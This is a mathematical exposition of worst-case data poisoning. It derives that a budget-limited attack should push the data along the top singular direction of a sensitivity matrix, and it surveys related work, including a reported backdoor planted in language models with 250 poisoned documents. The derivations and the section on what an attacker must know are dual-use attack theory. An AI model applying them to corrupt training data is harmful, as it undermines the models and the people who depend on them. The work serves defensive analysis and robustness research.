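# Worst-case data poisoning along the top singular direction of a model's sensitivity matrix

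## Background: poisoning, linear and kernel models, and singular values

Data poisoning means changing or adding training data so that the model trained on it behaves worse, or behaves as an attacker wants. Attackers can do this because developers gather much of their data from places they do not control, such as public web pages and outside contractors. A worst-case analysis finds the most damaging changes of a given size. When the changes are small and the limit is on their total squared size, the most damaging attack pushes the data along the single direction that the model's sensitivity matrix amplifies most. This matrix maps a small change in the data to the resulting error of the model. The argument uses regression models, whose trained parameters can be written as a formula, and singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs.

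### What attackers aim for

According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), the first known poisoning attack, in 2006, corrupted a system that generated signatures for computer worms. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 100 later papers and sorted the attacks by what happens once the model is in use.

An *availability attack* lowers the model's overall accuracy. Researchers attacked an early spam filter this way with training emails that were labeled "spam" but contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter then blocked more legitimate messages. Cinà and colleagues call such attacks "indiscriminate", while a later survey, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), calls them "untargeted". A *targeted attack* changes the model's answers on a few chosen inputs but not on others. A *backdoor attack* plants a trigger, such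 as a small patch of pixels or an odd phrase, and the model behaves normally until an input contains it.

Worst-case analysis under a budget mainly concerns availability attacks, where the damage is measured by a single number, the error over all the data. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, measured how large that damage can be even in linear regression. In models that predicted doses of the blood thinner warfarin, poisoning changed the predicted dose by 93% on average for three quarters of the patients, and by 359% for a tenth of those patients. They also point out that their derivation covers attacks on specific predictions if one computes the attacker's gain only on the targeted inputs.

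Analyses of this kind usually assume that the attacker fully knows the training data and the learning algorithm. NIST concedes that this is a very strong assumption, but explains that the main reason for making it is to test a system against the worst adversary it could face.

### From experiments to models that can be solved

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported the largest poisoning experiments on language-model pretraining up to that time. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest had trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter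 model's training tokens. The team did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic safety training.

The result weakens the assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the dataset as it grows. It does not identify the worst possible attack, even for backdoors. Souly and colleagues reproduced one attack from earlier work, which succeeded with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. A better-designed attack might need fewer, and no number of further training runs could rule that out.

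Searching for the worst attack directly is hard because the attacker wants to maximise the error of a model that is itself trained to minimise error on the poisoned data, so each candidate poison requires retraining the model. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) handled this for a then-popular type of classifier by gradient ascent, which repeatedly shifts one added data point slightly in the direction that raises the error and refits the classifier. In the runs the paper displays, on pairs of handwritten digits with 100 training images, a single such point raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The error surface has many peaks, and the procedure climbs to a good one, but there is no proof that it is the highest.

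Any known attack therefore gives only a lower bound on the worst-case damage. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) derives an approximate upper bound by replacing the error on new data, which is hard to maximise, with the training loss on the clean and poisoned data together. The bound holds as long as the clean training loss tracks the loss on new data and the defender's filter does not remove important clean examples. It is reasonably tight only if the model fits the poisoned data well.

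A lower bound on the worst-case damage, found by search, can be far below an upper bound found by approximation. This gap can close in a model with an exact solution, because we can write the damage as an explicit function of the data and maximise it, or at least its leading term, without search.

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models with a controlled fraction of corrupted text and measured the rise in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a language model predicts, on clean text. They then proved that if the training objective depends analytically on the poison rate, which is a strong form of smoothness, and the clean model sits at a well-defined optimum, the damage generically grows as the square of that rate, so doubling the poison would quadruple the damage. Their measurements instead fitted power laws with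 non-integer exponents. They could reproduce such exponents in a ridge regression model with heavy-tailed data by cutting off extreme examples at a level that depends on the poison rate. They hypothesize, but have not yet shown, that a similar mechanism operates in language models. The poison in their solvable model is a prescribed shift of the labels, so the theory describes how damage grows with the amount of poison but not which poison is worst.

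### Least squares, ridge and kernel ridge regression

Take $n$ training examples, each with $d$ numerical features and one numerical label. Stack the features into an $n \times d$ matrix $X$ and the labels into a vector $y$. A linear model predicts the label of an example $x$ as $w^\top x$, where $w$ is a vector of weights. *Least squares* picks the weights that minimise the total squared error $\|Xw-y\|^2$, and setting the gradient to zero gives

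$$w = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y .$$

The inverse exists only if no feature is an exact linear combination of the others, so there cannot be more features than examples. When some features nearly duplicate others, the inverse exists but has very large entries, and a small change in the labels can change the weights a lot.

*Ridge regression* adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights. It minimises $\|Xw-y\|^2+\lambda\|w\|^2$, where the positive number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and its solution is

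$$w = (X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y ,$$

with $I$ the identity matrix. This inverse always exists.

A case with one feature and two examples illustrates the effect. Let the features be 1 and 2 and the labels 2 and 4, so that the true slope is 2. Least squares gives this slope exactly, since $w = (1\cdot 2+2\cdot 4)/(1^2+2^2) = 2$. If an attacker raises the second label from 4 to 5, the slope becomes 2.4. Under a ridge penalty with $\lambda=5$, the clean slope is 1 and the poisoned slope is 1.2. The penalty halves the change caused by the poison, from 0.4 to 0.2, but also halves the slope learned from clean data.

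Both formulas are linear in $y$, so the effect of changing the labels is exactly proportional to the change. The features also appear inside the inverse, so the effect of changing them is only approximately proportional, and only for small changes. In the unpenalised example, raising the second feature from 2 to 3 lowers the slope from 2 to 1.4, but a change ten times as large does not lower it ten times as much.

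A quadratic penalty can also pull the weights toward a reference point other than zero, such as the weights the model had before the latest round of training. Continual learning methods often use such a penalty. They train one model on a sequence of tasks, and the model must adapt to each new task without losing what it learned from earlier ones, whose data may no longer be available. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) studies availability attacks in this setting, with an attacker who can strike repeatedly as new tasks arrive.

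Linear models cannot fit curved relationships between the original features and the label. *Kernel ridge regression* removes that restriction at little cost in mathematics. An algebraic identity lets one rewrite the ridge prediction for a new example $x$ as

$$x^\top X^\top (XX^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}y .$$

In this form the features enter only through inner products between pairs of examples: $XX^\top$ holds the inner products among the training examples, and $x^\top X^\top$ those between the new example and each training example. One can now replace the inner product with any valid kernel $k(x,x')$, a function that scores how similar two examples are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 for identical examples and falls toward 0 as the distance between them grows. Write $K$ for the $n\times n$ matrix of kernel values among the training examples and $k(x)$ for the vector of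 kernel values between $x$ and each of them. The prediction becomes

$$f(x) = k(x)^\top (K+\lambda I)^{-1}y .$$

With the ordinary inner product as the kernel, this is ridge regression again. In the two-example case above, $(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y$ is $(0.2,\ 0.4)$, and the predicted slope is $1\cdot 0.2+2\cdot 0.4=1$, as before. With a Gaussian kernel, the same formula fits smooth curves. The solution is still exact and linear in the labels.

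### Why some neural networks behave like these models

Neural networks are not linear in their parameters, and in general nobody can write down the trained network as a formula. Very wide networks are a partial exception. Near its starting parameters $w_0$, a network's output is approximately

$$f(x,w)\approx f(x,w_0)+\nabla_w f(x,w_0)^\top (w-w_0),$$

which is a linear model in $w-w_0$, with the gradient $\nabla_w f(x,w_0)$ playing the part of the features. In a wide network with suitably scaled starting weights, so many parameters share the work that each needs to move only a little during training. The gradient hardly changes, and the approximation stays good from start to finish. Theorists call this lazy training. Fitting such a network with squared error and a quadratic penalty on movement away from $w_0$ amounts to kernel ridge regression on whatever the starting network leaves unexplained.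 The kernel is the inner product of gradients, $\nabla_w f(x,w_0)^\top\nabla_w f(x',w_0)$, known as the *neural tangent kernel*. Hu and Duan appeal to this picture when they argue that the error terms in their own approximation should be small for heavily overparameterised models. Many practical networks do change their internal features substantially as they train, and for those the linear picture is less reliable.

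A frozen network with a trained last layer needs no such approximation. In the fine-tuning setup that Cinà and colleagues describe, a developer downloads a pretrained network, freezes the part that turns inputs into features $\phi(x)$, and trains only a classifier on top. If that classifier is linear and the developer fits it with squared error and a ridge penalty, the solution is the ridge formula with $\phi(x)$ in place of $x$. Other losses, such as the logistic loss usually used in classification, have no closed-form solution, but training the last layer is still a convex problem.

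### Singular values and the two norms

A matrix turns input vectors into output vectors, and it generally stretches some inputs more than others. Consider

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $A$ maps the circle of vectors of length 1 to an ellipse. The longest half-axis of the ellipse has length $\sqrt{45}\approx 6.71$ and comes from the input $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The shortest has length $\sqrt5\approx 2.24$ and comes from $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. These two lengths are the *singular values* of $A$. The two inputs are its *right singular vectors*, and the directions of their outputs, $(1,3)/\sqrt{10}$ and $(3,-1)/\sqrt{10}$, are its *left singular vectors*. The *top singular direction* is the input direction with the largest singular value, here $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. Its sign does not matter, since $A$ stretches the opposite vector by the same factor.

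Testing the coordinates one at a time would miss the top singular direction. The inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ map to $(3,4)$ and $(0,5)$, both of length 5, but the unit-length input that mixes them equally, $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, maps to a vector of length 6.71. Similarly, an attacker who alters one number at a time can overlook a more damaging combination.

Every real matrix, square or not, has such a description. The *singular value decomposition* writes it as

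$$A=U\Sigma V^\top ,$$

where the columns of $V$ are the right singular vectors, the columns of $U$ the left ones, and $\Sigma$ has the singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The vectors in each set have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. One can read the factors from right to left: $V^\top$ splits an input into its components along the right singular vectors, $\Sigma$ multiplies each component by its singular value, and $U$ places the results along the left singular vectors.

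Two measures of a matrix's overall size follow. The *spectral norm* is the largest singular value,

$$\|A\|_2=\sigma_1=\max_{\|u\|=1}\|Au\| ,$$

and the *Frobenius norm* is the root of the sum of the squared singular values, which also equals the root of the sum of the squared entries:

$$\|A\|_F=\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\cdots}=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}^2} .$$

In the example the spectral norm is 6.71 and the Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{45+5}=\sqrt{50}\approx 7.07$, in agreement with the entries, since $9+16+25=50$.

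The spectral norm is the length of the largest output that an input of length 1 can produce. The Frobenius norm determines the average response, because the squared output length, averaged over all input directions, is $\|A\|_F^2$ divided by the number of inputs. For $A$ the average squared length is 25 and the largest is 45, so the worst case is less than twice the average. The ratio can be far larger in high dimensions. If a matrix has 1,000 inputs and only one nonzero singular value, an input along the top direction produces a squared output length 1,000 times the average. Random corruption can therefore look almost harmless in a system that a deliberate change of the same size would badly damage.

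The Frobenius norm also measures the attacker's own changes. Collect every alteration to the features and labels of a dataset in a matrix $\eta$; its squared Frobenius norm is the total squared size of the alterations. Hu and Duan limit the attacker by requiring

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\eta\|_F^2\big]\le M ,$$

where $M$ is the budget for an attack on one task and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the expected value, because the attacker may choose the changes at random. A limit of this form says nothing about how many examples the attacker touches. One large change to a single example and many tiny changes spread over the whole dataset can cost exactly the same.

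## The sensitivity matrix and why the whole budget goes to its top direction

The budget limits only the total squared size of the changes, so the attacker can choose how to distribute them. The damage from a change depends on how far it moves the trained model and how harmful that movement is. For small changes, we can compute both with calculus and combine them into the sensitivity matrix.

### From a change in the data to a change in the parameters

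Write $Z$ for all the numbers in the clean training data, features and labels together, and $L(w,Z)$ for the average training loss of a model with parameters $w$. The developer minimises

$$L(w,Z)+\tfrac12 (w-w_0)^\top H\,(w-w_0).$$

The regulariser $H$ is a matrix that sets how strongly the penalty pulls the parameters toward the reference point $w_0$ in each direction. A ridge penalty is the case where $w_0$ is zero and $H$ is a multiple of the identity. Hu and Duan use the previous task's model as $w_0$ and let the developer choose a new $H$ for every task.

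At the trained parameters $\hat w$ the gradient of this objective is zero:

$$\nabla_w L(\hat w,Z)+H(\hat w-w_0)=0 .$$

Now suppose the attacker replaces $Z$ with $Z+\eta$. Training ends at slightly different parameters, $\hat w+\delta w$, which satisfy the same condition on the poisoned data. Expanding that condition to first order and subtracting the clean one leaves

$$Q\,\delta w+G\,\mathrm{vec}(\eta)+H\,\delta w\approx 0,\qquad Q=\nabla^2_{ww}L,\quad G=\nabla^2_{wZ}L ,$$

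where $\mathrm{vec}(\eta)$ stacks all the changes into one long column. The matrix $Q$ is the Hessian of the training loss. The matrix $G$ has one column for each number in the dataset, holding the rate at which the training gradient changes as that number changes. Solving for the parameter change gives

$$\delta w\approx-(Q+H)^{+}\,G\,\mathrm{vec}(\eta).$$

The superscript $+$ marks the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists. If the loss is flat in some parameter direction and the penalty does not act there, the pseudoinverse gives the smallest $\delta w$ that solves the linear equation. Loosely, $G$ turns a change in the data into a push on the parameters, and $Q+H$ is the stiffness that limits how far they move.

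The regression with features 1 and 2 and labels 2 and 4 gives a quick check. With half the average squared error as the loss and no penalty, $Q$ is 2.5 and the formula becomes

$$\delta w\approx -0.4\,\eta_{x_1}-0.8\,\eta_{x_2}+0.2\,\eta_{y_1}+0.4\,\eta_{y_2}.$$

The label coefficients give exactly the same result as refitting, but the feature coefficients are accurate only for small changes. If the second feature rises by 0.1, the predicted fall in the slope is 0.08 and the true fall is 0.078. If it rises by 1, the predicted fall is 0.8 and the true fall is 0.6.

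### From the parameters to the damage

Let $D(w)$ be the quantity that the attacker wants to raise, for example the loss on clean data. To second order,

$$D(\hat w+\delta w)-D(\hat w)\approx\nabla D(\hat w)^\top\delta w+\tfrac12\,\delta w^\top P\,\delta w ,$$

where the damage weighting $P$ is the Hessian of $D$. Assume for now that the clean model minimises $D$, so that the gradient is zero and $P$ has no negative eigenvalues. Substituting the formula for $\delta w$ then gives

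$$\text{damage}\approx\tfrac12\|S\eta\|^2,\qquad S=P^{1/2}(Q+H)^{+}G ,$$

with $\eta$ from here on standing for the stacked column. The minus sign has gone because only the length of $S\eta$ matters. With $p$ parameters and $N$ alterable numbers in the data, $S$ has $p$ rows and $N$ columns.

The choice of $P$ can change which direction has the largest gain. Suppose a unit change along one data direction moves the first parameter by 2, and a unit change along another moves the second parameter by 1. If squared errors in both parameters count equally, the gains are 2 and 1. If a squared error in the second parameter counts nine times as much, the gains are 2 and 3, and the attacker switches to the second direction.

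This form of the matrix comes from Proposition 2.4 of Hu and Duan. Their attacker wants to raise the total excess risk over every task so far, which is the amount by which the model's expected loss exceeds that of the best single model. Neither side can compute it, because the true distributions are unknown and the old data are gone. Hu and Duan therefore replace each task's risk with its training loss and expand that loss around the task's own optimum $w_s^*$, where the gradient is zero. Only quadratic terms remain at second order, and their sum has the weighting

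$$P_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\nabla^2_{ww}L(w_s^*,Z_s).$$

The attacker can alter only the current task's data, so $Q$ and $G$ belong to that task alone, while $P_t$ covers all tasks. A parameter error that hardly affects the current task can still do a lot of harm if many earlier tasks depend on that parameter. The paper defines the attacker's objective as the expected value of $\tfrac12\|S\eta\|^2$ plus remainder terms, and states that its approximate solution puts the budget along the top right singular vector of $S$.

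### Cook's most harmful perturbation

Statisticians had derived nearly the same matrix decades earlier, out of concern about imprecise models rather than attackers. They started from the influence function, also known as the influence curve, which measures how an estimate responds when one observation gets a little extra weight. It follows from the same differentiation as above. Adding a small weight $\epsilon$ to the loss $\ell$ on an example $z$ moves unpenalised parameters by about $-\epsilon\,Q^{-1}\nabla_w\ell(\hat w,z)$.

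Cook (1986), in *Assessment of Local Influence*, wanted to perturb many things at once and thought the influence curve might be "more of a hindrance than a help" for this, because an analyst has to construct it from the true distribution, choose one of its many sample versions and then pick a norm. He instead put the perturbations in a vector, which could hold observation weights, changes to the explanatory variables or any other well-defined modification. He measured their effect by the likelihood displacement, which is twice the drop in the original model's log-likelihood when the perturbed estimate replaces the original one.

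For a step of length $a$ in the unit direction $l$, the displacement is $\tfrac12a^2C_l$ plus smaller terms, an expansion that Cook (1984), a technical report under the same title, sets out. The curvature is

$$C_l=2\,\big|\,l^\top\Delta^\top\ddot L^{-1}\Delta\,l\,\big| ,$$

where $\ddot L$ is the second derivative of the log-likelihood in the parameters and $\Delta$ its mixed derivative in parameters and perturbations. Take the training loss to be the negative log-likelihood, drop the penalty and set $P=Q$, and this curvature is exactly $2\|Sl\|^2$. Cook's direction of greatest curvature, the top eigenvector of $\Delta^\top\ddot L^{-1}\Delta$ by absolute eigenvalue, is then the top singular direction of $S$. He suggested that it might be the most important diagnostic to come out of the method.

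In one of Cook's examples, observers had estimated the sizes of 45 flocks of snow geese by eye, and aerial photographs supplied the true counts. Cook regressed the counts on the estimates and perturbed the weights of all the flocks together. The largest curvature was 14.37. For the mean of a simple random sample, it is always 2, whatever the values in the sample. The direction of largest curvature raised the weights of flocks with large positive residuals and lowered those of flocks with large negative ones, or the reverse. The many small changes do harm because they all tilt the fitted line the same way.

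Cook also had to put the perturbations on a common scale before comparing them, because explanatory variables come in different units. A poisoning budget likewise depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Expressing a feature in metres instead of centimetres changes which alterations count as small, and can change the top direction. Later statisticians worked on calibrating the method. Poon and Poon (1999), in *Conformal normal curvature and assessment of local influence*, rescaled the curvature to run from 0 to 1, with benchmarks for judging what is large. Zhu, Ibrahim and colleagues (2007), in *Perturbation Selection and Influence Measures in Local Influence Analysis*, considered the approach important but found that fundamental issues in it still lacked rigorous treatment.

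In *Leverage, local influence and curvature in nonlinear regression*, St Laurent and Cook studied small shifts in the value that a nonlinear regression model assigns to each observation. Under squared error, such a shift is equivalent to moving the label the opposite way. They found that the local influence of these shifts is closely related to leverage, which measures how strongly a fitted value responds to its own label.

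### Two matrices that resemble it

The *input Hessian* is the second derivative of a trained model's loss with respect to its input, with the parameters held fixed. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) proposed using it to detect poisoned models. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) proved that in kernel ridge regression, clusters of mislabeled poisons produce a rank-one spike in this matrix, meaning a single direction of unusual curvature. The size of the spike grows as the square of the attack's efficacy. Nonlinear kernels also have a regime, which Granziol calls near-clone, where the attack keeps its strength but the spike vanishes.

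The spike appears in a finished model as a result of one kind of attack, whereas the top direction of $S$ exists before any attack and depends on the clean data, the training objective and the damage weighting. The two directions are also in different spaces, because an eigenvector of the input Hessian has one entry for each feature of a single input, while the top direction of $S$ has one entry for every alterable number in the dataset.

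The other candidate is the data's covariance matrix, whose top eigenvector is the direction in which the examples vary most. This direction doesn't depend on the model or on how damage is measured, so it can differ from the most damaging one. For example, in least squares with all parameter errors weighted equally, the most damaging label changes act through the direction in which the features vary least.

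The covariance of the per-example gradients comes closer to $S$. If the attacker could only reweight examples, the columns of $G$ would be these gradients, up to a constant. But $S$ multiplies $G$ by $P^{1/2}(Q+H)^+$, so a large gradient has little effect if it lies along a direction where $Q+H$ is large, or if $P$ gives little weight to the error it causes. The gradients alone are guaranteed to give the top direction only if that factor scales every relevant parameter direction equally.

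### Why one direction takes the whole budget

Hold the clean dataset fixed, so that $S$ is a fixed matrix, and consider a non-shifted attack, whose changes are random and average to zero given everything the attacker knows. Let $C=\mathbb{E}[\eta\eta^\top]$ be their covariance. Its trace is the expected total squared size of the changes, so the budget requires $\operatorname{tr}C\le M$. The expected damage is

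$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\|S\eta\|^2=\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(SCS^\top),$$

which is linear in $C$.

Any covariance matrix splits into perpendicular unit directions $u_k$ with non-negative weights $c_k$, as $C=\sum_k c_k u_ku_k^\top$. Each $c_k$ is the amount of budget that the attacker spends along $u_k$. Since no unit direction has a gain above $\sigma_1$,

$$\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(SCS^\top)=\tfrac12\sum_k c_k\|Su_k\|^2\le\tfrac12\sigma_1^2\sum_k c_k\le\tfrac12M\sigma_1^2 .$$

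The attacker reaches this bound by putting the whole budget into the top direction $v_1$, which gives $C=Mv_1v_1^\top$. One way to do this is to toss a fair coin and change the data by $+\sqrt M\,v_1$ or $-\sqrt M\,v_1$. The average change is zero, but the damage does not cancel because, to this order, it is the same for either sign.

The attacker puts the whole budget into the top direction because returns do not diminish. Each unit of budget along $u_k$ adds $\tfrac12\|Su_k\|^2$ of damage no matter how much the attacker has already used there, so there is never a gain from moving on to the next-best direction. If several singular values tie for the largest, any division of the budget within their shared subspace does equal damage. In a near-tie, spreading the budget reduces the damage only slightly. For example, when the second singular value is 95% of the largest, moving half the budget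 to its direction reduces the damage by about 5%.

This result depends on the budget limiting the total squared size of the changes. A limit on the number of altered examples, or on the largest single change, restricts $C$ differently and can change the best attack.

In the two-example regression, the squares of the four coefficients of the slope change sum to 1, so the top direction is $(-0.4,-0.8,0.2,0.4)$. Moving along it lowers both features and raises both labels, and reversing the sign does the opposite. Using the clean loss as the damage gives $P=2.5$ and a predicted damage of $1.25M$, or 0.0125 when $M=0.01$. Refitting on the altered data gives a slope of 2.104 for one sign and 1.904 for the other, and the clean loss rises by 0.01256 when averaged over the two signs.

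Random noise with the same total energy, spread evenly over all $N$ entries, has covariance $(M/N)I$ and does expected damage $\tfrac12(M/N)\|S\|_F^2$. The best attack therefore beats it by a factor of

$$\frac{N\sigma_1^2}{\|S\|_F^2}.$$

In the example, this is 4. Cook had proposed both the largest curvature and the average curvature over random directions as summaries, and their ratio is the same number.

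The factor is often large even when the singular values are all alike. A matrix of rank $r$ has $\|S\|_F^2\le r\sigma_1^2$, so the factor is at least $N/r$, and the rank cannot exceed the number of parameters. In a linear regression with 10 weights and 1,000 alterable labels, the worst label change is at least 100 times as damaging as random label noise, because at least 990 of the 1,000 independent patterns of label change have no effect on the fitted weights, and most of the noise falls on those patterns. In a network with more parameters than data entries, this lower bound can fall to 1, and the attacker's advantage then depends entirely on how unequal the singular values are.

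### A parallel result for graph networks

Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, proved a similar result for networks that classify the nodes of a graph by repeatedly mixing each node's features with those of its neighbours. The attacker changes the feature matrix $X$ by $\Delta X$, under a limit on the squared Frobenius norm. With the nonlinear steps removed, the output changes by $\hat A^L\,\Delta X\,W$, where $\hat A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix, $L$ the number of layers and $W$ the product of the weight matrices. The attacker's best change has rank one. It shifts every node's features along the top singular direction of $W$ on the feature side, by an amount proportional to the square root of the node's number of connections, including its connection to itself.

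The concentration argument above explains why the whole budget goes to the top singular direction of the sensitivity matrix. This matrix maps the entries of $\Delta X$ linearly to the output change, and it is a Kronecker product of $W^\top$ and $\hat A^L$. Its top singular direction is the Kronecker product of the top singular directions of those two factors, so the graph (through $\hat A^L$) and the weights (through $W^\top$) contribute separately.

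This is nevertheless an attack on a finished model. The inputs change without any retraining, so the weights stay fixed and the theorem has no counterpart to $(Q+H)^+G$. The paper's comparison table lists the method for both training-time and test-time attacks, but the theorem covers only test-time attacks. The paper supports the linear algebra of the poisoning result, and its experiments show how well an optimum from a linear model works in a nonlinear one.

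### Large changes

With squared loss, a linear model and changes to the labels only, the parameters respond exactly linearly and the damage is exactly quadratic, so the formula for $S$ holds for a budget of any size. Other losses, other models and changes to the features introduce higher-order terms. Lazy training should keep these terms small, as Hu and Duan argue.

When Mafi and colleagues restored the nonlinear steps, the linear optimum was a strong attack but not reliably the worst one at the budgets they tested. They compared this closed-form change with a 40-step gradient search under the same budget. On Cora-ML, a graph of scientific papers and citations, the closed form cut accuracy by 57.4 percentage points and the search cut it by 76.2. On the PubMed citation graph, the closed form cut accuracy by 43.7 points, a single gradient step by 47.8, and the full search by 64.1. On three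 small graphs of university web pages, the closed form cut accuracy by 6.5 to 11.9 points more than the search on average, and its results varied less between runs.

A local analysis can also misjudge which examples matter. Cook compared two hypothetical observations whose removal would shift a regression's fitted values by the same amount. One had high leverage and a small residual, and the other had low leverage and a large residual. Their curvatures under small changes of weight were 0.02 and 6.9, respectively. Ranking by curvature would put the low-leverage observation far ahead, although deleting either would shift the fitted values equally. Cook concluded that an observation with strong local influence must also have strong global influence, but not the other way round.

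The pseudoinverse formula fails even for tiny changes if a feature is zero in every clean example and the model is trained without a weight penalty. Suppose the attacker sets that feature to a tiny value $\epsilon$ in one example that the model fits poorly. Least squares can then fit the example perfectly by giving the feature a weight of roughly the example's error divided by $\epsilon$. The formula predicts that the weight won't move, because the clean loss is flat in that direction. With any positive penalty on the weight, a small enough $\epsilon$ changes the weight only slightly.

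### Damage with a slope

The derivation assumed that the clean model minimises the damage function. Cook's setting guarantees this because he measures displacement with the same likelihood he maximised. He needed a longer curvature formula for points where the slope is not zero. In poisoning, the assumption usually fails at least slightly, because parameters that minimise a penalised training loss rarely minimise the loss on new data exactly. In continual learning, the newest model generally does not minimise the loss on older tasks.

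Let $g$ be the slope of the damage with respect to the data. If the parameters respond linearly, the damage from a fixed change $\eta$ is $g^\top\eta+\tfrac12\|S\eta\|^2$. The best change within the budget has components

$$\eta_k=\frac{g_k}{\mu-\sigma_k^2}$$

along the right singular vectors, where $g_k$ is the component of $g$ and the number $\mu>\sigma_1^2$ takes the value that uses up the budget. For a small budget $\mu$ is huge, all the denominators are nearly equal, and the attack follows $g$. As the budget grows, $\mu$ falls towards $\sigma_1^2$ and the component along $v_1$ takes over. If $g$ has no component along $v_1$ at all, the attack still turns that way once the budget passes a threshold.

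In an example with two data directions, whose squared gains are 4 and 1, the slope $(1,2)$ lies 63 degrees from the top direction. The best attack lies 60 degrees from the top direction when the budget $M$ is 0.01, 27 degrees when it is 1.25 and 4 degrees when it is 100. The changeover from slope to curvature comes at around $M=4\|g\|^2/\sigma_1^4$, where a pure slope attack and a pure curvature attack would contribute equally. The top direction is a good guide only if the quadratic approximation still holds at that budget.

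The linear term is zero in expectation when the random changes average to zero, which is why Hu and Duan state Proposition 2.4 for non-shifted attacks. Their appendix keeps the term for shifted attacks. An attacker who is free to shift the data can only gain by choosing the better sign of $v_1$ instead of a random one, which adds $\sqrt M\,|g^\top v_1|$ to the damage.

The slope still has some effect after averaging to zero. Hu and Duan write part of their remainder as $O(\|\eta\|^2)$, the same order as the leading term, so shrinking the attack does not make that part negligible relative to the leading term. When the damage has a slope at the clean model, any curvature in the parameters' response to the data adds a term of this order that survives the averaging. They note that the remainder vanishes when the loss is at most quadratic, but this requires the loss to be quadratic in the parameters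 and the altered data jointly. Squared loss meets that condition when only the labels change, as their later theorems for linear models assume, but not when the features change.

The ridge example with $\lambda=5$ shows how much can go wrong. The penalty holds the clean slope at 1, while the clean loss is lowest at 2. If the attacker moves the second feature by $h$ in either direction, the slope becomes

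$$1-\frac{h^2}{10+4h+h^2}.$$

The first-order effect and this feature's gain in $S$ are both zero, but the clean loss still rises by about $h^2/4$ on average over the two signs. The top direction of $S$ involves only the labels here, and a zero-mean attack along it with the same budget raises the expected loss by only $h^2/16$. Hu and Duan evaluate the derivatives at the task's unpenalised optimum, where the slope is 2, which gives the features non-zero gains. The resulting top direction does about $0.21M$ of damage, less than the $0.30M$ from the worst zero-mean attack.

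For small, zero-mean attacks, the concentration result is therefore safe to use in two cases. In the first, the clean model already minimises the damage function, and the error in the formula is third order or smaller. In the second, the parameters respond linearly to whatever the attacker can change. Neither case applies when the penalty is strong and the attacker can alter the features.

### What the attacker has to know

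An attacker needs to know the training data, the model, the regulariser and the damage weighting to find $v_1$ exactly. Not knowing one of these can only reduce the damage, by an amount that depends on how good the attacker's estimate is.

Suppose the attacker works from an estimate $\hat S$ that differs from $S$ by at most $\epsilon$ in spectral norm, and uses the estimate's top direction $\hat v$. Then

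$$\|S\hat v\|\ge\|\hat S\hat v\|-\epsilon\ge\|\hat Sv_1\|-\epsilon\ge\sigma_1-2\epsilon .$$

With an error of a tenth of $\sigma_1$, the attacker keeps at least 80% of the gain and at least 64% of the damage. This holds even if the top singular values are nearly tied and $\hat v$ points far from $v_1$, because the other direction is then almost as harmful.

The largest obstacle in a neural network is the Hessian, which has as many rows and columns as the network has parameters. Hu and Duan point to two standard approximations. The Gauss-Newton method builds the Hessian from first derivatives of the network's outputs and ignores their second derivatives, which is exact for a linear model. K-FAC replaces each layer's block with a Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices. How small $\epsilon$ is for a large network has to be measured. In continual learning, the attacker also needs the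 Hessians of earlier tasks to form $P_t$, and an attacker who arrives late cannot recover them from the current data. If the tasks are so alike that their Hessians are nearly proportional, the current Hessian is enough, because multiplying $P$ by a constant doesn't change the top direction.

Some evidence on how well a direction from one model carries over to another comes from test-time attacks. Mafi and colleagues computed their change on one graph network and applied it to four other architectures. On graphs with continuous features, the change kept 97% to 104% of its effect because the networks shared much the same top weight direction. It kept only 21% to 69% on graphs with binary features, where the networks did not share that direction.

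## Linear regression: which direction is the top one

In linear regression, we can write the sensitivity matrix in terms of the singular values of the data. We can then see why, when all parameter errors count equally, the worst label changes in ordinary least squares act through the direction in which the examples vary least. We can also see when a ridge penalty or a different measure of damage changes the top direction.

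### Label changes without a penalty

Write the singular value decomposition of the feature matrix as

$$X=\sum_j s_j\,b_j q_j^\top .$$

Each $q_j$ is a combination of features with length 1, each $b_j$ is a pattern of length 1 across the $n$ examples, and $s_j$ measures how much the examples vary along $q_j$. Take half the average squared error as the training loss and $H=\lambda I$ as the regulariser. A label change $\eta$ then moves the weights by

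$$\delta w=(X^\top X+n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top\eta .$$

The ridge formula in the background section has $\lambda$ where this one has $n\lambda$, because it started from the total squared error and not the average. If the attacker changes the labels along $b_j$, the weights move only along $q_j$, and the gain is

$$\frac{s_j}{s_j^2+n\lambda}.$$

Without a penalty this is $1/s_j$, so the weakest direction in the data has the largest gain.

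Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms. The two features rise and fall together, so the data contain little information about how their effects differ. An attacker slightly raises the recorded prices of houses with more rooms than their area suggests and slightly lowers the others. Least squares can fit this pattern only by moving the two weights far in opposite directions.

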